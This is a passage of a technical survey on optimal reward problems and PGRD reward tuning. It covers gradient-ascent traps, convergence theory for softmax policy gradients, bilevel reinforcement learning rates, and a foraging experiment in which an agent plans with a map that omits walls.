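Theorem 2 mentions only stable equilibria, which would rule out saddles, since a small push in the right direction carries θ away from one. However, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* that several analyses of policy gradients use theory that supports convergence to a locally optimal policy only from a start near such an optimum, not from any start as claimed. Most methods can guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, which may be a saddle. PGRD's convergence proof rests on the same theory, so this limitation probably applies to it too.

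### A trap with three actions

One parameter is enough to create a bad local optimum. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among actions A, B and C, which earn objective rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1. Its agent reward is −θ for A, 0 for B and θ for C, and τ = 1. The agent almost always chooses C, the best action, when θ is large and positive, and A when θ is large and negative.

The slope of U has one term for each pair of actions. The term is the product of their two probabilities, the difference between their objective rewards and the difference between the numbers that multiply θ (−1, 0 and 1). Adding the three terms gives

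dU/dθ = p_B p_C + 0.4 p_A p_C − 0.8 p_A p_B.

At θ = 0 all the probabilities are 1/3 and the slope is 0.067, so ascent moves toward a return of 1. It moves toward a return of 0.8 only if it starts below about θ = −0.33.

Now the agent plans with a wrong model, which predicts that A leads to a further reward worth 2 after discounting. PGRD does not adjust this reward. The scores become 2 − θ, 0 and θ. At θ = 0 the agent chooses A with probability 0.79, which gives more weight to the negative term. The slope is −0.022, and ascent heads toward 0.8. Ascent reaches 1 only if it starts above about θ = 0.31.

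A large enough θ would overcome the model's error. The return falls only slightly on the way, from 0.736 at θ = 0 to 0.732 at θ = 0.31, and then rises to 1. But gradient ascent follows the local slope upward, so it doesn't cross even this dip.

The return approaches 0.8 as θ falls without limit, but never reaches it. With a penalty of λ = 0.001, θ settles at about −3.4, where the return is 0.797. This is a stable equilibrium of the kind Theorem 2 allows.

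Giving each action its own reward parameter removes the trap. The slope of U with respect to an action's score is then p(r − U), where p is the action's probability and r its objective reward. C earns more than the average and B earns less, so C's score always rises and B's always falls. At first A's score also rises, because its reward of 0.8 is above the average of 0.736, and the probability of C drops slightly. But once C is four times as likely as B, the average exceeds 0.8, A's score starts to fall, and the agent ends up choosing C.

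### What planning does to a table reward

The example suggests that gradient ascent on table rewards does not get stuck at suboptimal points. For an agent that plans to infinite depth, part of this follows from how the planner turns rewards into scores.

List the rewards for all pairs of observation and action in a vector θ, and the planner's scores in a vector Q. As long as no plans tie, a small change in θ leaves the best action at each observation the same. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row (o, a) and column (o′, b) is T(o′ | o, a) if b is the best action at o′, and zero otherwise. The planner's equation is then Q = θ + γPQ, so a small change in θ changes the scores by (I − γP)⁻¹ times as much, where I is the identity matrix. By the chain rule,

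∇_θ U = [(I − γP)⁻¹]ᵀ ∇_Q U.

The matrix I − γP always has an inverse because multiplying any vector by γP shrinks its largest entry, which is also why the planner's scores were unique in the proof of Theorem 3.

The gradient in θ is therefore zero exactly when the gradient in the scores is zero. The gradient in the scores does not involve the model, because the return depends on the model only through the scores. So where the planner is differentiable, a wrong model neither adds nor removes stationary points.

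In the earlier two-state world, the wrong model predicts that the agent never moves. With γ = 0.9, raising the reward of the best action in a state by 1 raises that action's score by 10 and the other action's score by 9. Raising the reward of the other action by 1 raises only its own score, by 1. If the slopes of U with respect to the two scores are g and −g, the slopes with respect to the two rewards are 10g − 9g = g and −g, the same as without planning.

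At finite depth, I + γP + … + γ^d P^d replaces the inverse if the best actions are the same at every depth. This matrix is also invertible. If the best actions change with depth, the argument no longer guarantees invertibility.

The chain rule fails at kinks, where plans tie and P is not unique, which leaves a gap in the argument. The formula behind Theorem 3 of Sorg and colleagues partly closes this gap because it recovers the rewards from the scores, and small changes in the scores change the rewards only slightly. A kink therefore cannot turn an ordinary point into a local maximum, but ascent may still stall there. The argument also assumes exact gradients and λ = 0.

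If the agent also observes the full state and keeps returning to every state, the stationary points are harmless. The slope of U with respect to the score of an action is then τ times the product of three numbers:

- the share of time the agent spends in that state;
- the probability of the action;
- the action's advantage, meaning how much more objective reward it eventually brings than the policy's average choice there.

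The first two are positive at any finite θ, so a zero gradient means that no action has an advantage in any state. Such a policy is optimal by a standard result.

### Global convergence without a model

Usually, however, the best policy is deterministic, and a softmax agent approaches it only as θ grows without limit. Ascent then has no finite stationary point to reach, and we must ask which limit it approaches, because the gradient also shrinks to zero near bad deterministic policies.

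*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient ascent converges to the best policy for an agent that does not plan. The agent has a separate softmax score for every state and action and follows the exact gradient of its discounted return. The proof requires that every state have some chance of being the starting state and that the step size be at most (1 − γ)³/8. Under these conditions, the value of each state never falls from one step to the next, so it converges. The hard part of the proof is showing that no action still has an advantage in the limit, because the gradient can vanish even when one does.

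Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that after t steps the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has in any state during the ascent. They illustrate the role of c with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the initial probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, ascent came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When they swapped the first two, ascent first moved towards the action that earns 0.9 and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

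Both theorems concern discounted return, whereas PGRD's objective is a long-run average. The bounds grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so taking that limit does not extend them to average reward. Kumar, Shufaro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient*, therefore analyzed average reward directly and proved that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps if, under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

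*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) removes this condition, so its result also covers worlds with regions that the agent cannot leave. The result guarantees a return close to the best among policies that give every action a positive probability. This guarantee can be weak. In the earlier example of a robot that can always fall into a pit, every such policy eventually falls in.

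In both papers the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. PGRD adjusts softmax scores, so neither theorem covers it even at d = 0.

### How a wrong model can mislead a table reward

The global-convergence theorems do not extend to every agent that plans with a wrong model and a table reward. Suppose actions A, B and C are again worth 0.8, 0 and 1, with τ = 1 and γ = 0.95. In reality, the agent faces the same choice at every step. But in its model, A leads to place X, C leads to place Y, and B leads to either with equal probability, and the agent then stays there forever. The reward table has one entry for each action and one for each place.

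A reward of 0.01 at X adds 0.19 to the score of A, because the agent expects to collect it at every later step. It adds 0.095 to the score of B. Raising the reward for A by 0.01 adds only 0.01 to A's score. Gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on U, so nearly all the change comes through X and Y. This pushes the scores of A and C in opposite directions and leaves B's score halfway between them, as the single parameter did in the trap.

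Suppose the table starts with 0.1 at X and zero elsewhere. The scores of A, B and C are then 1.9, 0.95 and 0, and ascent moves toward A, which has a return of 0.8. An agent that started with the same scores but did not plan would reach a return of 1. The planner has no kinks and its matrix is invertible, so the wrong model adds no stationary point, but it changes the path of the ascent and therefore the limit that the policy approaches. A table reward thus does not guarantee that PGRD can overcome a wrong model, even with exact gradients.

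### How long the ascent can take

Where convergence to the best policy is certain, it can still take impractically long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed worlds in which an agent with a table of softmax scores needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring its average shortfall down to 0.07. Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The agent has exact gradients, begins by choosing uniformly among at most three actions in each state, and is equally likely to start anywhere.

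The worlds are chains in which delays compound. While earlier states remain unlearned, the right action in a later state looks worse than the alternatives, so ascent lowers its probability. The longer this lasts, the longer ascent takes to raise the probability again. The time to learn each key state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time to learn the key state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one key state takes 10,000 steps, those two, four and six places later take at least about 10⁶, 10⁹ and 3 × 10¹³ steps.

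These are worst cases, and the bird's table reward came close to the optimum within 5,000 steps. But the worst cases show that we can infer little from global convergence alone about what an agent will achieve in its lifetime.

### Few reward features

A compact reward limits the directions in which the scores can move. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies single-state agents whose action scores are weighted sums of features. In one example, three actions earn 12, 8 and 4, and two features can reproduce these rewards exactly, yet ascent fails to reach the best action from some starting points. In another, four actions earn 9, 8, 7 and 6, and no weighting of the two features comes close to these rewards, but ascent reaches the best action from every starting point.

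It matters more whether some weighting ranks the actions in the right order. With one feature, a correct ranking is sufficient, because every pair of actions then contributes a positive term to the slope of U, whatever the probabilities. A wrong model that adds fixed amounts to the scores changes those probabilities but cannot make the slope negative. The three-action trap fails this ranking condition because its feature puts B between A and C, although B earns the least.

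With several features, Lin and colleagues also need a condition on the angles between the features. A table without planning meets this condition, but the table with places X and Y does not. Their results suggest that a designer who knows roughly how good the actions are could check the ranking that the features allow before adding more features.

The recency reward's shortfall at small planning depths is not necessarily due to a local optimum, since no setting of its four weights gave the best behaviour at those depths. A learning curve can level off because the ascent has reached a local optimum or because the reward family contains no good reward, and one cannot tell which from the curve alone.

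### Partial observation

The two-fork example shows that a table reward can have a bad local optimum when the agent does not see the full state. Ascent from p = q = 0.5 leads to a return of 1, but ascent from p = q = 0.4 leads to 0.8. If the agent could see at the second fork which way it went at the first, it could learn to match that choice, and the bad local optimum would disappear.

In general, no method is likely to avoid such traps efficiently. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied an agent that observes nothing and chooses each action with a fixed probability. They proved that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always found them in polynomial time would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The result extends to agents that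 react only to their latest observation, including PGRD agents with a table reward.

The proof uses a graph problem. There are n rooms, some linked in pairs, and n actions, each of which takes the agent straight to one room. The agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever it chooses the room it is in or a room linked to it. If it spreads its choices evenly over j rooms with no links among them, its average penalty is 1/j per step. The largest such set of rooms gives the lowest possible average penalty, and finding the size of that set is NP-hard.

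Vlassis and colleagues treat discounted cost, but the construction also works for long-run average cost, because the share of time the agent spends in a room then equals the probability of choosing that room.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two rooms on the left and three on the right, and every left room is linked to every right room. Choosing evenly between the left rooms has a cost of 1/2, and choosing evenly among the right rooms has a cost of 1/3. From the first policy, moving a small probability ε to the right raises the cost by about ε, so gradient ascent stays on the left.

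The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so it does not imply that PGRD will do badly in any particular world with partial observation. Vlassis and colleagues leave open how hard it is to get close to the best policy, and they describe a special case that is easy to solve.

### Sampling noise and steep softmax policies

PGRD estimates its gradient from single steps of experience, and the noise can move θ into the wrong region. In the three-action trap with a correct model, θ = 0 is on the good side of the boundary at −0.33. If we treat the noise as Gaussian, then with a step size of 0.1, PGRD still has roughly a one in five chance of ending up at 0.8. A step size of 0.01 lowers the chance to about one in 500, but learning takes ten times as long.

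Lin and colleagues proved that, in their one-state problems with suitable features, gradient ascent with noisy rewards still converges to the best action with probability one if the constant step size is small enough. The noise shrinks along with the gradient as the policy becomes more certain.

A high τ causes a different difficulty by making U(θ) nearly flat in some regions, with steep changes between them. With two actions, an action's probability p changes with its score at a rate of τp(1 − p). At τ = 100, as in the foraging experiments, this rate is 25 when the scores are equal, 0.0045 when they differ by 0.1 and 0.0000002 when they differ by 0.2. A lower τ smooths U(θ), but because Sorg and colleagues kept rewards between −1 and 1, it would also prevent the agent from acting decisively.

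Plateaus can arise at any τ when a reward lies at the end of a long sequence of actions. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states in which one of four actions leads forward and only the last state gives a reward. If the agent chooses that action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient with respect to the action probabilities is exponentially small in the chain's length H, at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 1,000, the gradient and the second derivatives are below 10⁻¹¹⁹. An agent that learns from experience would in practice never reach the reward, so its gradient estimate would be zero.

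### Remedies and their costs

A designer can run PGRD from several starting points and keep the best result. In the trap with the wrong model, a start drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 reaches the good side with probability 0.34, so ten starts all fail only 1.5% of the time. But if a reward had 20 independent traps like this one, a single start would avoid them all less than once in a billion tries. Each run also uses experience, and the designer has to measure its return, so restarts suit a simulator better than an agent that has to learn during a single lifetime.

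Zhang and colleagues propose escaping saddles by periodically taking a larger step, so that the noise can push θ off them. They prove convergence to approximate local optima of the discounted return under two main conditions. First, rewards must all be positive or all be negative. The worm reward is zero on most steps, so the designer would have to add a constant, which makes the gradient estimates noisier unless a suitable baseline offsets the constant. Second, every change in θ must alter the policy. A table reward violates this at d = 0, because adding the same amount to all the rewards at one observation changes nothing, though fixing one entry per observation would solve that. Escaping saddles doesn't help with the three-action trap, which is a true local optimum, or with the long chain, where the second derivatives are too small for the method to find a way out.

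Richer reward features can remove a trap, as three separate parameters did for actions A, B and C. But they don't always, since the example with places X and Y still had a trap with five parameters for three actions. Richer features also give PGRD more to learn, which probably slowed learning for the bird with the table reward.

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, so that it doesn't settle too early. For a table of softmax scores and exact gradients, Mei and colleagues proved that the bonus makes the shortfall shrink exponentially instead of as 1/t. But the shortfall is then measured against the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus. With a bonus of weight 0.1 and free scores for A, B and C, that policy earns 0.976 instead of 1. Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off after a while or gradually reducing it, though they proved only partial results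 for gradual reduction.

In the one-parameter trap with the wrong model, the same bonus moves the boundary between the two outcomes from θ = 0.31 to about −0.85. Ascent from θ = 0 then reaches a return close to 1, but ascent from θ = −1 still ends near A. For policies built on features, *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves exponential convergence with the bonus in the limit of very small steps. The proof requires features that can express the action values, including the bonus, up to an amount that depends only on the state. Four recency weights would rarely meet this requirement.

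Agarwal and colleagues use a stronger penalty, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The resulting bound on the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem, but enormous. For 27 states, five actions, γ = 0.95 and a shortfall of 0.1, it is at least 4 × 10¹⁶.

Replacing softmax itself may work better. In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) found that softmax remains flat even with an entropy bonus, and that no polynomial bound is known for the combination. They use a rule in which an action's probability falls as a power of its score deficit, together with a matching bonus. With two actions and one setting of this rule, an action 20 points behind keeps a probability of about 0.4%, compared with two in a billion under softmax. In the tabular, discounted setting, they proved that the experience needed grows only polynomially,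 even with noisy gradients. PGRD could use such a rule, since it needs only a smooth link from scores to probabilities. A wrong model would still distort the path of the ascent.

The natural policy gradient addresses that distortion by rescaling each step so that, at least for small steps, the change in the policy does not depend on how the parameters encode it. In the example with places X and Y, the wrong model affects only the encoding, so the agent would reach C. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with a table of scores and exact gradients, the method comes within ε of the best discounted return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. This is 8,000 steps for γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. However, the agent would have to estimate from experience a matrix with a row and a column for every reward parameter. For a table with 27 states and five actions, the matrix is 135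 by 135.

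## Guarantees stronger than convergence to a local optimum

Natural gradient steps may remove the distortion that a wrong model causes for a table reward, but they don't remove the poor local optima that come from a compact reward or a partial view of the state. A designer who chooses from a finite list of rewards can get a guarantee that covers those cases too.

### Choosing from a finite list

Bratman and colleagues sketch such a guarantee. Their outer learner treats each candidate reward as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that one pull gives a fair sample of a machine's payout and leaves the other machines unchanged. Neither assumption holds when the arms are rewards, because a bird that has just switched to a new reward starts wherever the old one left it, and its first few steps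 are poor evidence of how many worms it will eat in the long run.

The remedy is to keep each reward long enough to judge it. The time this takes is the mixing time, measured here as the number of steps after which the expected average objective reward stays within ε of its long-run value. The designer doesn't know this number in advance. Bratman and colleagues therefore use AtEase, an algorithm for choosing among ready-made policies from Talvitie and Singh's *An Experts Algorithm for Transfer Learning*. It works in rounds of increasing length:

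1. The agent runs with every candidate for the same number of steps, and the outer learner records each average return.
2. The agent runs with the best candidate for further batches of the same length. If the return of a batch falls more than ε/4 below the recorded one, the outer learner drops that candidate for the round and moves to the next best.
3. Once a candidate has lasted a set number of batches, or none is left, a new round starts with longer trials and the full list.

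The second step detects candidates that did well in their first trial by luck, and the third retries those that may need more time to do well. Talvitie and Singh use a two-state world to show why trials may need to be long. One policy earns 0.5 per step almost at once, while another earns nothing until it reaches the second state and 1 per step from then on. Two standard bandit algorithms switched too often to discover the second policy's value, but a simplified AtEase found it quickly. On an ordinary ten-armed bandit, where trials can be short, the simplified AtEase converged much more slowly than the others because it kept giving poor candidates longer trials.

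According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer's return comes within ε of what the best candidate would earn. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the best candidate's mixing time, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, including the number of candidates. Neither paper includes a proof. Bratman and colleagues derive their result from Talvitie and Singh's, who omit the proof because the result resembles an earlier one.

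This guarantee bounds the distance from the best reward in the list, however the agent uses a reward. It requires the agent to follow one fixed policy for each reward, and a bird that plans three steps ahead with a map that omits the walls still does so. It also requires a finite mixing time for every candidate. The guarantee becomes doubtful if the agent learns its model, because trying one reward then changes how the agent behaves under the others.

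Bratman and colleagues mention a second guarantee, for an outer learner that can pick a different reward in each situation. Q-learning converges to the best rule for picking rewards if the planner's model is fixed, the outer learner sees the full state, and there are finitely many states and rewards. Such a rule can do better than any single reward.

### The price of a finite list

A designer could cover a continuous reward space with a fine grid. Giving each of the four recency weights 21 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 produces 194,481 candidates and puts every θ in that range within 0.1 of a candidate. If U changes by at most L per unit of θ, the best candidate's U is at most 0.1L below the maximum over that range. Just one 1,000-step trial of each candidate would take 194 million steps, whereas PGRD ran for 5,000 steps in the first foraging experiment. Halving the bound takes about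 16 times as many candidates with four weights and about 2³²⁴ times as many with the table reward.

Searching the grid is inefficient because AtEase evaluates each candidate without using results from its neighbours. PGRD does use information about nearby candidates, in the form of a gradient, but none about candidates farther away. Bratman and colleagues recommend PGRD for infinite reward spaces, where their bandit algorithms don't apply.

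A more recent method, *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), chooses among candidate rewards for agents that learn by trial and error. It keeps a separate policy for each candidate and uses the policies' results on the true task to decide which one to train next. In simulated robot tasks, the chosen rewards did about as well on average as rewards written by experts, with up to eight times less computation. The paper's theorem guarantees results comparable to training on the best candidate alone, but it assumes that this candidate is ahead in total return whenever the candidates have had equal training. This excludes the paper's motivating case, in which one reward looks best early on and then levels off. An older, weaker bound covers that case.

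### Bilevel reinforcement learning

Most recent theory on tuning rewards by gradient belongs to bilevel reinforcement learning, which has two nested problems. An outer problem chooses the reward parameters θ, and an inner agent learns a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. Let φ be the policy's parameters, J(φ, θ) the inner agent's return and F(θ, φ) the outer objective. The task is to maximize

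Φ(θ) = F(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) maximizes J(φ, θ).

The gradient of Φ is called the hypergradient. It includes the effect of θ on the inner solution:

∇Φ = ∂F/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂F/∂φ.

In the optimal reward problem, the first term is zero because the agent's reward affects the designer's objective only through the agent's behaviour. This term matters in the most common application, where the outer problem fits a reward to human preferences between pairs of trajectories.

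The difficult factor is dφ*/dθ. At an inner optimum the gradient of J with respect to φ is zero, and it has to remain zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²J/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∂²J/∂φ∂θ.

For example, if J = −½(φ − 2θ)², then ∂²J/∂φ² = −1 and ∂²J/∂φ∂θ = 2, so dφ*/dθ = 2, which matches the maximizer φ* = 2θ. For a neural network with a million parameters, ∂²J/∂φ² is a matrix with 10¹² entries, so researchers have recently been looking for ways to avoid computing it.

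In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) avoid the matrix by adding an entropy bonus to the inner objective. With a bonus of weight 1/τ, the best policy is a softmax over its own long-run scores. The derivative of log π(a | s) is then τ times the difference between the expected total of discounted reward gradients after taking action a and the average of that total over all actions. PGRD computes ∇ log μ with a formula of the same form, but it gets the totals from the agent's model, d steps ahead, while Saxena and colleagues estimate them from experience in the real environment.

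### What the new rates measure

Three other papers from 2026 prove rates for related problems. In Saxena and Aggarwal's *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, the inner policy must also satisfy a constraint, such as a safety budget. Mao, Liu and colleagues' *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* studies a learner that must infer an expert's reward while interacting with the expert. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal's *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* covers policies and value estimates that keep updating while the reward changes.

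All four papers bound the average squared length of the hypergradient, but none bounds the distance from the best reward. The table gives the complexity of reducing that average to ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Work | Outer updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |
| Mao and colleagues | 1/ε² | Not given |
| Gaur and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

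Since ε refers to the squared length, a gradient of length 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.01. At a rate of 1/ε², reaching that length takes 10,000 samples times an unknown constant, and reaching a length of 0.01 takes 100 million samples times the same constant.

The 1/ε in the first row follows from how much each ascent step raises Φ. Suppose the gradient of Φ changes by at most L per unit of θ. An exact ascent step of size 1/L then raises Φ by at least ‖∇Φ‖²/(2L). If Φ can rise by at most D in total, the average squared gradient over N steps is at most 2LD/N, which falls to ε when N is 2LD/ε. Saxena and colleagues use about 1/ε trajectories per update to reduce the noise to the same level, for a total of about 1/ε² trajectories.

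An earlier method, in *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025), needs 1/ε³ samples. It replaces the nested problem with a single objective that penalizes a suboptimal inner policy. The resulting gradient has a squared bias of about σ² and a variance of about 1/(σ²B), where σ is an adjustable parameter and B is the number of samples per update. Reducing both to ε requires σ² = ε and B = 1/ε², and the method still takes 1/ε updates, which gives the total of 1/ε³.

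These rates describe how fast the gradient shrinks, which Theorem 2 of Sorg and colleagues does not. But Theorem 2 concerns the limit of θ, whereas Saxena and colleagues bound an average over the whole run. The last θ, which their algorithm returns, could be worse than that average. Their bound also includes error terms that more samples don't remove, because the inner agent's policy class and value estimates may be too limited.

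### From a small gradient to a good reward

A small gradient guarantees a good reward only under a further condition. The best known is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which for maximization requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every θ,

½ ‖∇Φ(θ)‖² ≥ μ (Φ_max − Φ(θ)).

If μ = 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.01, the shortfall from the best value is at most 0.0005. The shortfall is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every stationary point is a global maximum. *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (2022) explains that the condition is weaker than strong convexity, the usual assumption that a function curves like a bowl.

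The 2025 method with a rate of 1/ε³ required the PL condition for a combination of the outer and inner objectives. Saxena and colleagues dropped the requirement for the outer objective, so their theorem covers more problems, including ones with bad local optima, but doesn't guarantee that the search avoids them.

*Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization* (2024) proves convergence to a global optimum if a penalized objective satisfies the PL condition, either in the outer and inner variables together or in each block separately. Reward tuning often doesn't satisfy such a condition. In the trap with three actions, for example, the gradient shrinks to zero as the return approaches 0.8, although a return of 1 is possible.

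The objective return U cannot satisfy the PL condition for all θ unless it is constant. If we follow the gradient downhill from any θ that is not optimal, the shortfall from the optimal return grows at a rate of ‖∇U‖². The condition says this rate is at least 2μ times the shortfall, so the shortfall grows at least exponentially. With μ = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 would exceed 1 after about 23 units of time, which is impossible because the objective reward lies between 0 and 1. The condition could still hold in a limited region, such as around a good optimum, but then the designer has to start there.

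Experiments confirm that better gradients don't prevent a method from getting stuck in local optima. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tuned an environment around an inner agent. In tasks where the return changed steeply, a method that was given the inner agent's reward got stuck in local optima. Their method, which estimates that reward and discards the least certain directions, avoided them.

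### What the inner agent must achieve

Saxena and colleagues assume that the inner objective satisfies the PL condition. They prove that the inner policy then approaches an optimal one exponentially fast, until sampling and approximation errors prevent further improvement. Because the inner agent trains in the real environment, it behaves near-optimally there, as far as the policy class allows.

Even this assumption is hard to justify. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) points out that the known PL inequalities for policy gradients are not uniform, and it is unclear whether a single constant μ would suffice. Gaur and colleagues constructed a counterexample with smooth policies and a suboptimal stationary point. Instead of assuming the condition, they add a strong penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy, which gives the inner problem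 a single optimum near that policy. The inner agent then only has to find this local optimum of the penalized return, but it is still an optimum in the real environment. A penalty this strong probably also limits how much the reward can change the agent's behaviour.

In Mao and colleagues' outer problem, much as in PGRD, the learner knows its true reward but tunes the parameters of a separate reward to earn more of the true one. The inner problem estimates the expert's reward from its observed behaviour. This estimate and the learner's tuned reward then determine how both parties act. The theorem assumes that the learner can compute this joint policy for the real game and that the inner problem is strongly convex. They justify the strong convexity by the convexity of the likelihood loss, which need not hold when the reward is nonlinear in its parameters.

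Saxena and Aggarwal come closest to the case of a limited agent, because their outer objective evaluates the policy that the inner algorithm actually returns, even if that policy is flawed. To differentiate this objective, they replace every reward r used in training with a random value that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the value is 2 with probability ½ + r/4 and −2 otherwise, so a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625. The reward parameters then affect training only through these probabilities, so they can compute the gradient from the gradients of the log probabilities, as PGRD does for actions, without differentiating through the learning algorithm.

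Although this gradient formula doesn't require a good inner policy, Saxena and Aggarwal prove separately that the inner policy is near-optimal in the real environment, up to an error that depends on the policy class. The random rewards are also why the method needs so many samples. An inner run needs about 1/ε² samples to reach accuracy ε, and longer runs increase both the variance of the gradient estimate and the bound on how fast the gradient can change.

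The assumption of near-optimality matters for reward tuning because an agent that always found the best policy would not need a separate reward. The bilevel papers have other reasons for an outer problem, such as unknown human preferences or an expert with its own goals. Their near-optimality results therefore don't cover an agent that plans three steps ahead with a wrong model, the kind that needs a different reward.

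### What would carry over to PGRD

The counting argument behind the 1/ε rate applies however the policy is produced, as long as there is a limit on how fast the gradient of U changes. That condition is plausible at d = 0, and for deeper planners if a smooth approximation replaces the maximum. With noisy estimates from single steps, the usual form of the argument would give a bound of about 1/ε² steps, and the bias from β would add an error that more steps don't remove. A proof would also have to handle the correlation between successive steps of a single run.

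Such a bound might have little practical use. At τ = 100 and d = 6, the norm of ∇ log μ can reach 1,200, so L could reach a million. The bird can eat at most about 0.16 worms per step, so D = 0.16. Even with exact gradients, reducing the average squared gradient norm to 0.01 could then take 32 million updates.

A designer could also apply Saxena and Aggarwal's random rewards to a planner with a wrong model. The agent would draw a random version of its reward before each plan, and the gradient would come from the probabilities of the draws, which have no kinks. But the bird, whose moves used to depend on reward differences of a few hundredths, would then plan with rewards of 2 and −2. This would make it a different and probably much worse agent.

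The hypergradient formulas do not carry over, because they assume that the agent responds to rewards as an optimal agent in the real environment would. In the earlier example, where the agent's model swapped the outcomes of A and B, a gradient based on the true transitions moved θ the wrong way. Saxena and colleagues' method would also move θ the wrong way for this agent, because it estimates the effect of a reward from real trajectories.

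One could instead define the inner problem in the agent's own model and only the outer problem in the real environment. An agent that plans without a depth limit would then solve the inner problem by computation alone, however wrong the model, and the inner optimality assumption would no longer concern its performance in the real environment. An agent with d = 3 does not solve even this inner problem, but it doesn't need to, because PGRD differentiates the three-step plan itself without assuming that the plan is optimal.

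## Using reward learning to make up for a poor model

For any error in a planner's model, a table reward has some setting of θ that cancels it, but PGRD has to find that setting by trial and error. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a fixed, incorrect model.

### A map without walls

The experiment used the foraging world with three corridors. The bird saw its own square and the worm's, but it planned with a fixed map that left out the walls between the corridors. On this map, the end of each corridor is one move from the end of the next, but the real route takes five. PGRD tuned the table reward for 50,000 steps at planning depths from 0 to 6. Each learning curve averages 36 trials.

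Birds at every planning depth eventually reached the optimal return, so gradient ascent found rewards that made up for the missing walls. Sorg and colleagues estimate that learning with the bad map was more than 10 times slower than in the first foraging experiment, where the model was correct. Deeper planning slowed learning further, and the bird with d = 0, which never uses the map, learned fastest.

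The starting reward mattered a great deal. Birds that began with the objective reward, as in the first experiment, explored so badly that PGRD learned little. The map's false shortcuts probably caused this. Suppose the bird is at the right end of the top corridor and the worm is at the right end of the middle one. On the map the worm is one move down, so moving down scores γ, or 0.95, ignoring failed moves and later meals. Moving left, which is how the real route begins, scores γ³, or about 0.857, because on the map the bird can then go down and right to reach the worm in three moves. At τ = 100, a bird that plans far enough to see both routes tries to move down into the wall about 10,000 times as often as it tries to move left.

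Such a bird rarely goes left unless a move fails, and it usually turns back before a second failure takes it to the left column. If failed moves go in each direction equally often, it gets around the wall about once in 1,500 steps. A bird acting at random in the earlier version of this world ate about once in 170 steps. Since PGRD changes θ only when the bird eats, the bird that starts with the objective reward has very little to learn from.

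Sorg and colleagues therefore set the starting rewards to random values between −0.001 and 0.001. At d = 0, rewards in this range make one action at most 1.2 times as likely as another, so the bird began by acting almost at random. Sorg notes in his thesis that PGRD has no principled way to explore. It follows its current policy and learns from the results.

The map may not be the only cause of the tenfold slowdown, because the two experiments also started from different rewards. The bird with d = 0 ignores the map, so any difference in its learning speed between the experiments must come from the starting reward or the step size. Comparing depths within the second experiment is fairer, since all the birds started the same way and each depth had its own tuned step size. But deep planners might also learn slowly from near-zero rewards with a correct map, and Sorg and colleagues did not report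 that comparison.

The experiment shows that reward tuning can recover from a wrong model, but it gives no reason to keep the model. The bird that ignored the map reached the same return sooner and with less computation. Learning a new model was also quicker than tuning the reward. In the first experiment, a bird with d = 6 that learned its model by counting outcomes did well with the objective reward after about 1,500 steps.

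### A possible reason for the slow learning

Poor conditioning may explain part of the delay, though the experiments do not test this. In a poorly conditioned problem, gradient ascent improves some combinations of parameters quickly and others very slowly.

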